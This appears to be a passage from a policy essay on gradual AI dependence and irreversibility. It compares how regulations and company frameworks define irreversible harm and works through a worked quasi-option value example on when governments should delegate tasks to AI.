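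If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert also gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The question covers only how those countries are governed by then, not whether their citizens could later restore democracy. Judging by the record since 1900, some probably could, unless AI had made that less likely.

Nobody can fully check a forecast of permanent loss. If people had lost control of their institutions by 2100, forecasters still wouldn't know whether later generations would regain it. Forecasters therefore can't build a track record on the most important question, but they can build one on smaller questions, such as whether a given country's tax office will be able to work for 30 days without AI in 2030. Repeated failure on these would be a reason to trust someone's views about permanence less, though accuracy would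 not prove those views right.

### Irreversibility in laws and company policies

Official rules refer to irreversibility in several ways, usually in connection with harms much smaller than an existential catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, focuses on AI capabilities that could cause harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Harm is irremediable in this sense if there is no feasible way to put it right.

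Slow harm could meet that last condition but fail the others. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A gradual loss of influence might do neither. It would also be hard to measure, because existing studies can show little about the early loss of skills across a whole profession.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a much lower threshold for irreversibility. When the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must weigh, among other factors, how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. The Act also treats a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. Here "irreversible" can hardly mean permanent, since engineers can eventually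 rebuild almost any power station.

A test of whether individual outcomes can be reversed can miss dependence on AI. If an AI system overcharges a taxpayer, the tax office can easily reverse the error with a refund, but the refund doesn't restore the office's ability to work without AI. Dependence could therefore build up over millions of reversible decisions and become very hard to undo.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. This covers changes that would take extraordinary effort or time to undo, as well as permanent ones. The broad definition is sensible for a regulator, because waiting for proof that a change is permanent would mean acting too late. But a risk could meet this description and still be far from existential.

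The first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, is closer to the self-correction criterion. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Whether a path is clear depends on what people know at the time, so they might later discover a way to regain control, or find that a path that had seemed clear doesn't work.

Under the U.S. statute's narrower definition of existential risk, none of this would count unless everyone might die. A harm that is irreversible under one official definition may therefore be irrelevant under another. To apply any of these definitions to slow harm, officials would still have to specify what counts as recovery.

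### Deciding before anyone knows

Officials often have to decide whether to delegate a task before they know if they could take it back. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that avoiding an irreversible choice has extra value, called quasi-option value, if people may learn something useful later.

Suppose that delegating a task to AI yields 10 now. Later it will yield either a further 20 or a loss of 30, with equal probability, and everyone will by then know which. There are three cases to compare:

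- If delegation is irreversible, it is worth 10 + ½(20) − ½(30) = 5.
- If officials wait until they know the result, they delegate only in the good case, which is worth ½(20) = 10.
- If delegation is reversible, they get 10 now and keep the system only in the good case, which is worth 10 + ½(20) = 20.

An official who ignored the possibility of learning would delegate irreversibly, because that is worth 5 and never delegating is worth nothing. Waiting is better because it lets officials avoid the loss of 30. The quasi-option value is 10, the full value of waiting, because waiting would be worth nothing if officials learned nothing from it.

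Delegating now can be better than waiting even if they aren't certain they could reverse it. Let p be the chance that they could take the task back without loss if it went badly. Delegating now is worth 5 + 15p, which is more than waiting if p is above one third. If they could certainly take the task back but would lose something by doing so, delegating now would be better as long as that loss was below 20. These limits apply only to this example, but the same method works for other numbers.

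Keeping a choice reversible can also be worth paying for. Reversible delegation is worth 10 more than waiting, so the government should be willing to spend up to 10 on training inspectors, keeping records and running regular drills without AI. This spending can look wasteful if judged only by daily output, because it helps only if the AI system fails or people want to replace it.

The case for waiting depends on how much people will learn. Suppose officials get a signal that is correct with probability q in both the good and the bad case, and delegate only if it is favorable. Waiting is then worth 25q − 15, which is better than irreversible delegation only if the signal is correct more than 80% of the time. If the signal were as unreliable as rising variance in the simulated population, which catches 90% of collapses but gives false alarms in 49% of good cases, waiting would be worth 3.6,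 less than irreversible delegation.

A poor signal matters less when the possible loss is larger. If the loss were 300 instead of 30, irreversible delegation would be worth −130, and officials should reject it even if they expected to learn nothing. The same would be true of many choices that carried a real chance of existential catastrophe, although people would still disagree about the probability and size of the loss.

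Some information about a system comes only from using it, so people learn little by waiting. A trial in one region, with experienced staff ready to take over, could provide this information without making the whole country dependent on the system. Governments can restrict access to an AI model and lift the restriction later, but a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall every copy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

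A country that waits can fall behind its rivals. In the original example, a government that would lose more than 5 this way does better to delegate at once, even if it can never take the task back. Every country might reason this way and end up with an irreversible arrangement they would all have preferred to delay. An agreement to wait would remove this loss if each government could verify that the others were keeping to it.
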